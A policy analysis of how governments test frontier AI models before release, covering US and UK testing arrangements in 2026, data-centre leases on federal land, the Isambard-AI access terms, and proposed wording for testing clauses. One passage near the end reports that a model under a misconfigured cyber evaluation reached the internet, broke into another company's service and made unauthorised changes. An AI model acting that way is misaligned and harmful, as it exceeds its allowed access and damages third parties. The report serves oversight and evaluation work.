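Less information has become public since then. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped. As a result, the most detailed public accounts of joint government testing are still about two models from 2024, which their developers have long since replaced.

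### Washington changes the terms

The American arrangement changed repeatedly in 2026. By May, NIST had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs". Neither the old nor the new versions have been published, so the public cannot tell whether the institute gained or lost access. The stated aims now include a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which is a separate concern from product safety.

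On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409, the source of the 30-day window. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can grant access and help the government choose the trusted partners that receive the model next.

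The order moved much of the authority over testing away from the institute by putting the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the framework. It has them consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. It also narrows which models are covered, because a model qualifies by its cyber capabilities alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would apparently fall outside the framework, though the institute could still test it under its own agreements.

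The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to three possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

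*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the framework by its August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House on 4 August, and the companies there agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the known details come from Nolan's sources and other press reports. They describe a scheme for closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

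Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme. This is odd, given that nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion may also hurt the companies that make them, some of which fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Officials reportedly asked developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This would avoid the trouble the institutes had with o1, but it gives up the early testing that Anthropic and OpenAI both found valuable in 2025, when testers attacked prototypes that the developers still had time to redesign. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on access even for the company's own employees. Those limits would hinder a developer that uses its unreleased models for its own research, and might deter some from volunteering.

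The word "voluntary" also became less accurate over the summer. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the August framework was part of a "de facto licensing regime". If a government can stop a release by other means, volunteering for a review is weak evidence of a developer's goodwill.

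### The UK institute loses access

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make the UK AI Security Institute wait to test their models until the US had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that it considered first review natural "because they're American companies".

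Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. No report shows that OpenAI withheld a model, though OpenAI declined to comment.

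The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet patched their software, so limiting how many people have it early on makes sense. But the UK institute exists to look for this kind of danger, and it had tested Mythos 5 only two months before.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with their own government. Nothing in the published British documents had entitled the institute to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic broke no known agreement.

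### The accord and the institute's independence

In late September the White House also obtained an accord on how companies police themselves, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines followed in December. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

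These dates make the accord easier to check than anything in the testing agreements. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired its auditor. They may not learn whether the auditor has found anything, since the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audit. The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. Such an auditor may be useful, but it has no access to the classified knowledge that is the main argument for testing by governments. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement in May, is not among the six.

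The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, ABC News reported. The US institute would be the obvious choice, but it was struggling by November. Its director had left in April after only days in the job, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the institute belongs to the Commerce Department. Both spoke anonymously, so their account is weaker evidence than the published documents.

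Critics of the new reporting line worry that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Either could be right, but as long as the institute publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its findings have been softened.

### Which weaknesses could a contract address?

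A contract is best suited to reaching developers that decline voluntary testing agreements. Companies can stay out of these agreements, and Meta, for one, appears in neither of NIST's announcements of them, although it joined the August discussions and signed the accord. A state that offers land or computer time can require testing in return. This works only on companies that want what the state has, so it would not reach a foreign developer with its own chips or an American one that can get its electricity elsewhere.

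A contract would give less protection against governments that change the terms. It would bind the state that signed it as well as the developer, so a department could not change the review period or the list of covered models by itself, as Washington seems to have been able to do in 2026. But it could not bind a government that had not signed. If Anthropic had held a British compute contract with a testing clause in September, it would have had to give Britain access to Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it to wait. The clause would have given Anthropic a reason to push back, and the company might have had to pay if it didn't. It might still have decided that disappointing the White House was the greater risk. A duty on developers also would not keep a testing institute funded, staffed or independent.

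Secrecy is the weakness a contract could most easily fail to fix, because the parties can keep a contract as confidential as a memorandum. The clause would need to require publication of a few basic facts, such as which model and version the institute tested, when it received the model and when the developer released it. These facts don't reveal how to build a weapon or copy a product. The institutes published most of them for Claude and o1 in 2024. They left out only the number of days they had, which an outsider would most need to judge whether a developer had kept its promise.

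## Has testing ever been a condition of public compute?

US policy included such a condition for about six months in 2025. Six days before he left office, President Biden signed an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centres. It told the departments leasing the land to require tenants to sign a memorandum on model evaluations with the US institute. President Trump revoked the order that July, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it. The Energy Department has since chosen developers for several sites without announcing a testing term. In Britain, the contract for using the state supercomputer Isambard-AI does not require users to submit models for testing.

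### The bargain in Biden's order

Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites for "frontier AI data centers" by the end of February, if possible. They were then to invite proposals by the end of March and announce the winners by 30 June. The order defined frontier AI data centers as those able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. Biden wanted them running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

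Tenants would lease the land at a market price and get quick handling of their federal permits. They would also pay for nearly everything else, including environmental reviews, any new power lines and eventual demolition. The departments would write ten sets of terms into the leases. The law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) lists all ten, and most have little to do with a model's capabilities. For example, tenants would have to buy enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour, and plan how to offer spare computing power to small firms.

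Section 4(h)(v) required private parties "owning or operating frontier AI data centers" to sign a memorandum of understanding on testing with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of the US institute. The memorandum was meant "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" so that the government could assess their "national-security or other significant risks". It would cover any model that a company built, bought, altered, ran or kept at the site, or handled as part of its work there.

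A second term, section 4(h)(vii), came close to requiring testing. It required tenants to help the government use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence, including by helping it regularly assess the "national-security implications" of any model developed on a federal site. Tenants also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national security work, on terms no less favourable than market rates.

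The access in (h)(vii) is for using a model, not examining it. An intelligence agency that licenses a model to sort documents gets a working product, presumably after release and with its safeguards on. The recurring assessments are closer to what the US institute does, but "implications" could just as easily mean how useful a model would be to the armed forces as how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands. The order did not specify who would carry out these assessments or how often.

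### A binding duty to sign a non-binding document

The lease required the tenant only to sign the memorandum. If the tenant had refused, it would have broken the lease, and the department could have used whatever remedies the lease gave it. But if the tenant had signed and then, a year later, declined to let the institute examine a new model, it would have broken only the memorandum, and memoranda of this kind usually have no legal force.

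A careful department could have closed this gap. The order called for lease terms that "accomplish" each aim, so a government lawyer could reasonably have added a term requiring the tenant to follow the memorandum throughout the lease. The institute could also have made parts of the memorandum binding. But the order required neither. Its drafters chose a softer duty for testing than for security, though they evidently knew how to write one with consequences. Leases had to "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines" for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights. Biden also instructed the Defense Department to issue regulations, with "appropriate penalties", on protecting computing hardware at its sites, and the Energy Department to impose much the same rules where the law allowed.

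They may have had good reasons to use a memorandum rather than list the tests in the lease. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda with the institute only five months earlier, so developers had already accepted the form. A memorandum is also easier to revise. Testing methods change every few months, while a data centre lease lasts a decade or more. If the lease had listed the tests, the Energy Department would have had to reopen it each time the institute wanted a new test.

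The memorandum also suited an arrangement in which the landlord and the tester were separate bodies, because the institute would have had its own signed document, contacts at the company and confidentiality rules.

The order left most of the important terms to the testing agreement itself. It did not mention model release, so a tenant could have waited until after release to offer its models for evaluation. It set no number of days, did not address whether testers would get a version without safeguards, and required nobody to act on the results. The 2024 memoranda at least provide for access before release, according to NIST. If the institute had offered tenants the same text, the order would have produced a reasonably useful agreement, but a tenant seeking weaker terms could have pointed out that the order didn't require more.

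The assessments in (h)(vii) had one advantage over the memorandum, because the lease itself would have required tenants to collaborate, and a tenant that stopped would have breached a binding contract. But the duty applied "as appropriate" and only to models developed on federal sites. A court would struggle to decide how much collaboration is appropriate, and a company could satisfy a loose reading by attending one meeting a year.

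The departments had discretion too. They had to include the ten sets of terms only as far as their legal authority, national security and the public interest allowed, again "as appropriate". A secretary who thought a testing memorandum would deter bidders could have argued that the public interest favoured leaving it out. An executive order instructs officials and does not bind companies, so a company had no obligation to the institute until it signed a lease with a department.

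### The tenant might not have the model

Whoever owned or operated the data centre had to sign, and that could easily be a different company from the one that trained models there. Under Biden's order, the owner of the facilities did not have to be the company that operated them or worked at the site, and the criteria for choosing tenants referred to AI training by "the applicant or third-party partners".

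A property company might lease federal land, build a data centre and rent the whole building to an AI developer. If the property company signed the memorandum, it could let testers into the building or set aside some machines for them, but it would have no right to hand over its customer's model and probably no usable copy of it. The order placed these duties on "non-Federal parties", defined as private entities that contract with one of the two departments under the programme. The developer would not be one, because it has signed nothing with the government. The memorandum would secure testing of the model only if the property company had made the developer accept testing in the rental agreement, which the order did not require.

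The term on American-made chips applied to "AI developers owning and operating" the data centres, while the testing term applied to anyone owning or operating one, developer or not. This wider wording meant that a developer could not avoid the testing term by letting another company hold the lease while it ran the building. But it still did not cover a developer that was only a customer. Given the different wording of the chip term, this gap looks like a choice, or at least a missed opportunity.

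For a developer that did run its own site, the order was broad. It covered models "run" or "stored" there, so if a company trained a model on private land in Texas and later served it to customers from a federal site, the memorandum would have applied to that model. One lease might have brought most of a company's product range under the memorandum. The company could have avoided this by keeping its most sensitive models elsewhere, but it would have lost some of the value of a large new data centre.

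The order also limited which data centres it covered, but not which models. A cloud company with a frontier data centre might run thousands of models for its customers, most of them small and harmless, and the term applied to them all. The institute had too few staff to look at more than a handful, so the memorandum would have needed to narrow the list. A tenant's lawyers could have negotiated over that too.

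### No sign of a lease before the revocation

Gibson Dunn warned its clients in January 2025 that the incoming administration might repeal or modify the order, although the firm thought Biden and Trump might agree on building data centres. They did agree on that, and Trump's departments kept looking for federal land to lease, but they missed Biden's deadlines and used their own terms.

In April 2025, after the deadline for inviting proposals had passed, the Energy Department was still asking industry for information. In its Federal Register notice, the department linked the plan to an order Trump had signed on 23 January. On 23 July, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked Biden's order in Section 4. The next day, the department announced that it had chosen four sites and would "move forward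 with plans to invite private sector partners".

The Energy Department issued the first of several calls for applications, for the Idaho National Laboratory, on 8 September that year, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The department had therefore not yet asked for bids when Biden's order lapsed, and it is very unlikely that it had signed a lease under that order, though no official document seems to confirm this outright.

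The evidence on the Defense Department is thinner. Its best-known offer of this kind was the Air Force's proposal to lease land at five bases for commercial AI data centres. Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* reports that the offer followed Trump's two orders on AI, including the one that revoked Biden's, so it also came too late. Nothing public suggests that the department signed an earlier lease with a testing memorandum attached.

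As a result, the order provides no evidence on how developers would respond to a testing clause. The institute never wrote the memorandum, no company had to decide whether a site was worth signing one, and no department had to decide whether to evict a tenant that ignored one. The order's text remains as an example of drafting, and as evidence that one administration's lawyers thought federal landlords could ask for such an agreement.

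The revocation is also weak evidence of hostility to testing. Trump cancelled the whole order, including its rules on clean power and labour standards, which his administration had much more obvious reasons to dislike. His officials kept the institute and signed new voluntary testing agreements in 2026. They may have considered the testing memorandum a burden on builders or not thought about it.

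Order 14318 put no testing term in its place. Its section on federal land instructs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites after consulting industry, and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases by competition. But these departments must consult the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, about which companies receive sites. Commerce must also launch an initiative to support large data centre projects financially. The order suggests loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

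A testing clause in a Commerce Department grant would avoid the split between landlord and tester, since Commerce would both fund the project and test the models. The order doesn't propose such a clause or rule it out, but the statutes authorizing each kind of support would limit what conditions Commerce could attach.

### The Energy Department's sites since 2025

In July 2025 the Energy Department put forward four sites, all with a nuclear past: Idaho, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. According to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, another law firm's guide, the department would judge bids on the readiness of the technology, the bidder's finances and its plans for getting permits. The stated purpose of the leases covers the facilities and their power supply, from design to dismantling,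 but not the models that will run there.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the Oak Ridge call, lists objectives that include more national computing capacity, support for the department's own scientific and security work, and leases that follow "best commercial practices" and minimise risk to the government. None of the listed objectives concerns model testing. Separate sections cover excluding "entities of concern" and disclosing foreign connections, so the department did mean to check its tenants for security risks. The objectives do not settle what a lease will contain, because the request also has an appendix of "possible mandatory clauses" and a draft lease, and the final text is subject to negotiation.

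Lawyers' advice to bidders is reasonable evidence that the calls for bids did not include a testing term, though it can't show what a negotiated lease might say. Gibson Dunn described the testing memorandum to its clients the day after Biden signed his order. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Idaho terms in similar detail but mentions no testing requirement, and neither do Hogan Lovells or Perkins Coie. Any bidder with a developer as a partner or customer would want to know about a duty to show unreleased models to the government, so it would be odd for three firms to leave it out.

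McDonald and colleagues report that rent under the Idaho terms would be mostly cash, but that applicants could propose contributions in kind and could discuss supplying computing power to the department or collaborating in other ways. A developer could presumably have offered early access to its models as part of a deal. The department would then have had to decide how much rent that access was worth, which nobody has had to do before.

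In return, the department was offering tenants land and faster environmental reviews. At Idaho, Hogan Lovells notes, it would not connect them to its own electricity network, share its federal water rights or provide fibre connections. Tenants would also get no direct funding. Land and faster reviews are worth having, but a department that provides only these has less to withdraw from a tenant that breaks a testing clause than one that also supplies the power.

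By the summer of 2026 the Department of Energy had begun choosing developers. On 20 July its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), picked Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) said the selection "does not constitute a final lease award". Nine days later the department chose Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, part of a privately funded project of more than $100 billion. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), covers jobs, electricity prices and the clean-up of the site but not model testing.

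Neither company is a frontier developer. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes Brookfield as an investment firm and Amentum as an engineering contractor. If the terms of Biden's order were still in force, Brookfield would have to sign a memorandum on evaluating AI models, but the companies that eventually train models at Paducah would not, unless they also owned or operated the data centre. Any testing clause for these sites would therefore have to cover the data centres' customers.

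Both announcements connect the sites to a different public promise, the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which new data centres are not supposed to push up household electricity bills. Officials presented the power plants at Paducah and Savannah River as consistent with that pledge, and at Paducah the planned capacity exceeds what the campus needs. The announcements do not show whether the leases will make the pledge binding. They do show that the administration is comfortable using federal land for aims beyond building data centres, so an objection to testing clauses would need to be about testing, not about conditions in general.

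There may still have been time to add a testing condition. In August 2026 the department turned down the bids for Oak Ridge, at least for the moment. A department spokesman said it would focus on "completing and signing leases" at Paducah and at another former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Applications at Idaho could continue on a rolling basis after the first deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*.

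A clause in any of these leases would take years to have an effect. The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. Even Idaho's faster schedule allows six to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction, followed by at least ten years of operation. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so several would come out before the clause applied to any. The clause would then have to remain workable into the 2040s. It might not if it named a particular institute, since the American and British institutes have both changed their names since 2023.

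### What users of Isambard-AI agree to

The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI with a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Users enter a contract with the university by clicking to accept its *Access Terms*. The contract binds the institution or company the user works for, so a doctoral student with the authority to accept the terms can commit a whole university to them.

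Isambard-AI's users may run only the project described in their application, and UKRI must have funded that project by grant unless Bristol agrees otherwise in writing. Users must share useful results with the public. They may "not use the System for any commercial use", and research on it must not be for "private or commercial consumption or gain". A frontier developer that trained its next product on Isambard-AI would therefore break the contract whether or not it let anyone test the model.

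This doesn't keep companies out altogether. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* invites researchers from industry as well as universities to apply for up to 10,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI and another machine, Zenith. Isambard-AI would use 10,000 chip-hours in less than two hours if all its chips were running. The scheme suits a company that wants to try out some code, and the ban on commercial use still applies to its work on Isambard-AI.

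A testing clause in this contract would mostly affect academic models, but some of these could still be worth testing. A specialised biology model, for example, could be dangerous even if its general abilities were far behind the frontier. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* offered time on Isambard-AI for projects in areas that included AI for biosciences and AI for defence and national security. The published selection criteria covered how well a project fit a priority area, how ambitious it was, and whether the applicants had used chips like Isambard-AI's before and now needed more of them, but not what the finished model might help someone do.

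#### Following government guidance

The Isambard-AI term that comes closest to a testing duty requires users to run any AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Companies and universities already have to obey the law, but guidance is normally only advice, and this term makes following it a contractual duty. If the British government published guidance advising developers to submit certain models to the UK institute before release, an Isambard-AI user with such a model would arguably have to submit it or lose access to the computer.

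That would create a kind of testing clause without changing the contract's wording, but the clause would be shaky. The term does not specify which government's guidance counts or what happens when two pieces of guidance conflict. It also covers how users "run" AI, which may not include what they do with a model after taking it off the machine. And a court might hesitate to enforce guidance as an obligation when the body that issued it presented it as advice.

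Users must separately comply with the EU's AI Act where it applies. The act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it exempts models built solely for scientific research, and most of what Bristol allows fits that description.

#### Information about models

Bristol can also ask users for information. The contract defines "Material" as everything a user puts on the system and any results the user derives from it, which on an ordinary reading includes a model trained there. Users must cooperate reasonably in providing information about their Material when UKRI or a British authority requires it from the university. They must also answer Bristol's reasonable requests to check that they are keeping to the terms. Bristol may share details of projects and Material with UKRI, or with the government where the government requires it.

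These duties require only a description of the model, which is a poor substitute for testing it. They also depend on someone having the right to require the information. UKRI has that right as the funder, but the UK institute, which has no statutory powers over models, does not obviously have it. Still, if a testing duty existed, the terms would let Bristol check whether a user had complied by asking for the date the user submitted the model and for the institute's acknowledgement.

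#### Losing access

The remedies are stronger than any in the published memoranda with frontier developers. Bristol may suspend a user if "it seems to us and/or UKRI" that the user is breaking the terms. It doesn't have to prove the breach or go to court first. The terms set no notice period, although Bristol is supposed to discuss the matter with the project's leader. Bristol can stop a running program if necessary to protect its legitimate interests, the system or other people's work. To end access permanently, it must reasonably determine that there has been a material breach, or that the user's work poses a security risk or could harm the system or other users.

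A user who thinks a suspension was unfair has little to gain by suing. The contract excludes liability for loss of use and wasted expenditure, and it limits most other claims to £1,000, except those over the handling of personal data. Bristol can seek compensation from users for losses they cause, including damage to its reputation. Few commercial developers would accept such one-sided terms from a supplier they were paying. Academic users accept them because the computer time is free and they have few other places to get it.

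#### The attached schedules

The attached grant terms and project description contain no testing duty. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces parts of the university's grant agreement with UKRI. UKRI can ask for progress reports, visit the team and inspect records to check how the university spent the grant, and it can request information on outcomes for up to seven years after the grant ends. These duties fall on Bristol, and users promise only not to do anything that would put the university in breach.

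One paragraph of the grant terms mentions advance approval, but it doesn't require a review of risky models. It acknowledges that running AI supercomputers raises new ethical and legal problems, makes Bristol and UKRI jointly responsible for bringing ethical issues to the right regulatory body, and forbids work that needs approval from starting without it. These rules apply to "the Project", which the definitions limit to buying, installing and running the computer and managing access to it. The definitions expressly exclude users' research on the computer.

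The same schedule lists the UK institute, under its original name, Frontier Model Taskforce, as one of the computer's intended users. The institute is there to do its own research and has no role in checking what other users build. The schedule adds that no use of the computer by the taskforce "will flow through to commercial outcomes". Read strictly, this might make it awkward for the institute to use Isambard-AI to find flaws in a company's product and then help the company fix them.

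Safety was still part of the reason for building the machine. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* describes a grant running from October 2023 to December 2029, partly to support "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". This purpose applies to the programme as a whole, so a user whose project has nothing to do with safety does not breach it. The other two schedules deal with personal data and software licences.

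Adding a testing duty would be much easier at Bristol than on federal land in Kentucky. The university may change the access terms whenever it reasonably and in good faith thinks it should, for instance to adapt to technical or regulatory changes. It must warn users of important changes before they take effect, but it doesn't need their signatures, because users accept the new terms by continuing to use the computer after those terms appear on the website.

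## What would a testing clause have to say?

Biden's 2025 order, as printed in the Federal Register, would have had tenants sign a memorandum "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", wording so vague that a judge would struggle to enforce it.

A third party can judge whether a duty was met if the clause names an act, the person who must do it and a date. "Facilitate" could become giving the institute a working login to a particular model by a particular day. "Collaborate" could become naming an engineer who answers the testers' written questions within two working days. The feedback that the US institute planned to give, according to NIST's 2024 announcement, could become a written report due on day 20. Somebody who knows nothing about AI could check all of this from emails and server logs.

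The institute also needs to be bound, but it often does not supply the compute. One possible model is the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of public template contracts for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. They pay for each project milestone separately, and the first milestone is that the project's partners sign their agreements with each other within 90 days. A funder could likewise withhold the first batch of computer time until the developer and the institute had signed a testing agreement.

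### Which models the clause covers

The trigger for testing should depend on facts in the developer's own records, such as the hours of public computing power it used. "State of the art" is unsuitable because, as Nolan reported, the American framework uses the phrase without clearly defining it. A secret threshold like the NSA's would not work either, because a developer can't know in advance what it is agreeing to.

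A testing clause that copied its threshold from existing law could miss the developers that use the most public compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A public award of 2 million chip-hours is large, equal to about 15 days on the whole of Isambard-AI. But on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would allow only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

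A low threshold would cover more models than either institute could test. The clause should probably impose a broad duty to notify and let the institute choose which models to test. This would also deal with the "minor update" problem, since the developer would report every new version and the institute would decide which ones matter.

> A testing clause might read, "The Developer shall notify the Institute at least 35 working days before it releases any version of a model that it trained using more than 100,000 Public Chip-Hours. The Institute shall state within 5 working days whether it will test that version. If it does not reply, the Developer need not submit that version."

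"Release" needs a definition too. A clause could define it as giving access to anyone outside the company except the testers. It would then count back from the first outside access instead of the public launch, as the June 2026 order does. This definition would still not cover a developer's own use of an unreleased model, which Nolan describes as a blind spot in many earlier proposals. A funder worried about internal use would have to name it as a separate trigger.

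### What the testers receive

The most useful vocabulary for access comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which describes three levels. With black-box access, testers can question a model and read its answers. They may also get a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn off the filters. Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal workings and train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning. With white-box access, they can inspect and change almost everything.

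More access gives testers better results but exposes more of the developer's secrets. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. A clause that requires a test but gives the institute no veto could reasonably start with black-box access, as long as that includes access to the version without safeguards, and move to grey-box access for a model much stronger than the developer's last.

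Testers also need information, such as the system prompt (the standing text a developer places before every conversation), which may explain why a model refuses a question. The developer's own test results help too. In one case, OpenAI told the evaluation non-profit METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer can provide such a statement with almost no effort, but it gives the testers little to check.

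> The clause could read, "The Developer shall give the Institute working access to (a) the version it intends to release, (b) the same version without safety training or filters, (c) the model's unedited reasoning, and (d) the system prompt, a list of the tools the model can use, and the results of the Developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities."

Developers already have some reason to expect a list like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's examples of adequate access include access to the model's reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. The code also excuses a developer from external testing if its model is already proven comparably safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A compute contract wouldn't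 need the second exception because it would name the evaluator.

### How many days before release

The same EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Developers often give testers much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside organisations rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

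The June 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, sets a period of "up to 30 days", so a developer that gave access to its model for one afternoon would comply. A testing clause needs to say "at least" to set a minimum period.

The clause also needs to leave time between the report and the launch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that having only a few hours or days to consider results makes informed decisions harder. Twenty working days for testing and five for reading the report add up to five weeks. That is a long delay for a company whose competitors release models every few months, and if the developer keeps changing the model, the testers may end up with an outdated version, as they did with o1. Banning changes would be a mistake, though, because it would stop the developer from fixing problems the testers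 find.

> *Illustrative wording:* "The Developer shall provide this access at least 25 working days before release. It shall describe in writing any later change to the model, and the Institute may extend the period once, by up to 5 working days, to test such changes."

### What the institute owes, and what happens if it is late

The Energy Department's template gives officials ten business days to accept or reject a piece of work. If they reject it, they must describe exactly what is wrong and give the company a chance to fix it. That procedure would suit a dispute over incomplete access. But if the officials miss their deadline, the template does not excuse the company from any of its duties or make the government liable. In a testing clause, that rule would let an understaffed institute delay a launch indefinitely by not responding.

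The opposite rule, which lets the developer release the model if the report doesn't arrive on time, is safer for the developer and probably better for the institute. Some models would reach the public without a finished test, but the delay would be the state's fault, and the institute would have a good argument for more staff. The testing period should start when the testers' access works and pause whenever that access fails. Otherwise, a developer could use up the period with a faulty login.

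> The clause could read, "The Institute shall send a written report within 20 working days of receiving functioning access, not counting days on which that access fails. If the Institute misses this deadline, the Developer may treat the test as complete. Before release, the Developer shall state in writing what it changed in response to the report and why it left any finding unaddressed."

The duty to reply goes a little further than today's voluntary arrangements without giving the institute a veto. A developer could still reject every finding, but it would have to put its reasons on record.

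### Secrets and accidents

The June 2026 order lists most of the subjects a confidentiality term should cover, including intellectual property, cybersecurity, insider risk and limits on use, but it doesn't specify the measures. Charnock and colleagues collect some measures that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who looked at what, and access only to what each tester needs. The model can also stay on the developer's servers while testers reach it through a controlled connection. A small company might struggle to build such a connection, but if it trained the model on a public supercomputer, the institute might be able to test the model there.

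Limits on how the institute uses the model matter as much as secrecy. Unlike the terms of NIST's ARIA tests, a testing clause has to permit oversight, but it can still bar the institute from using the model for other government work or showing it to a competitor.

A testing clause would also have to specify who pays if a test causes damage. Nolan describes a case in which Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a cyber evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The model reached the internet, broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. Under the Energy Department's template, the company that receives the money covers claims for injury or property damage arising from the project, except where government fault or negligence directly caused the harm. If a testing clause copied that term, a developer might have to pay for damage its model did while the institute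 was testing it, unless someone could prove the institute was careless. It seems fairer to make the institute responsible for its own test environment, since the developer cannot inspect it.

A testing clause could read, "The Institute shall use the model only to assess its risks and the Developer's compliance. It shall log all access, keep the model off the public internet unless the Developer agrees otherwise in writing, and pay for any damage that its test environment allows the model to cause. Either side may publish the model's name and version and the dates of access, report and release."

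### Who settles disputes

Existing contracts offer two models for settling disputes, and both are too slow. Under the Energy Department's template, the department's own agreements officer decides disputes that the parties can't settle informally. The company then has 90 days to appeal some kinds of decision to a senior official in the same department, whose answer is final. The University of Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI send all disputes to the courts of England and Wales. A testing period of 25 working days could end before either process had properly begun.

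Another problem with the template is that one side is the judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the June 2026 order, under which the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, because they have the necessary security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. These centres have contracts with the Defense Department, so they aren't wholly independent of the state, and a developer might want a say in which one judges its case.

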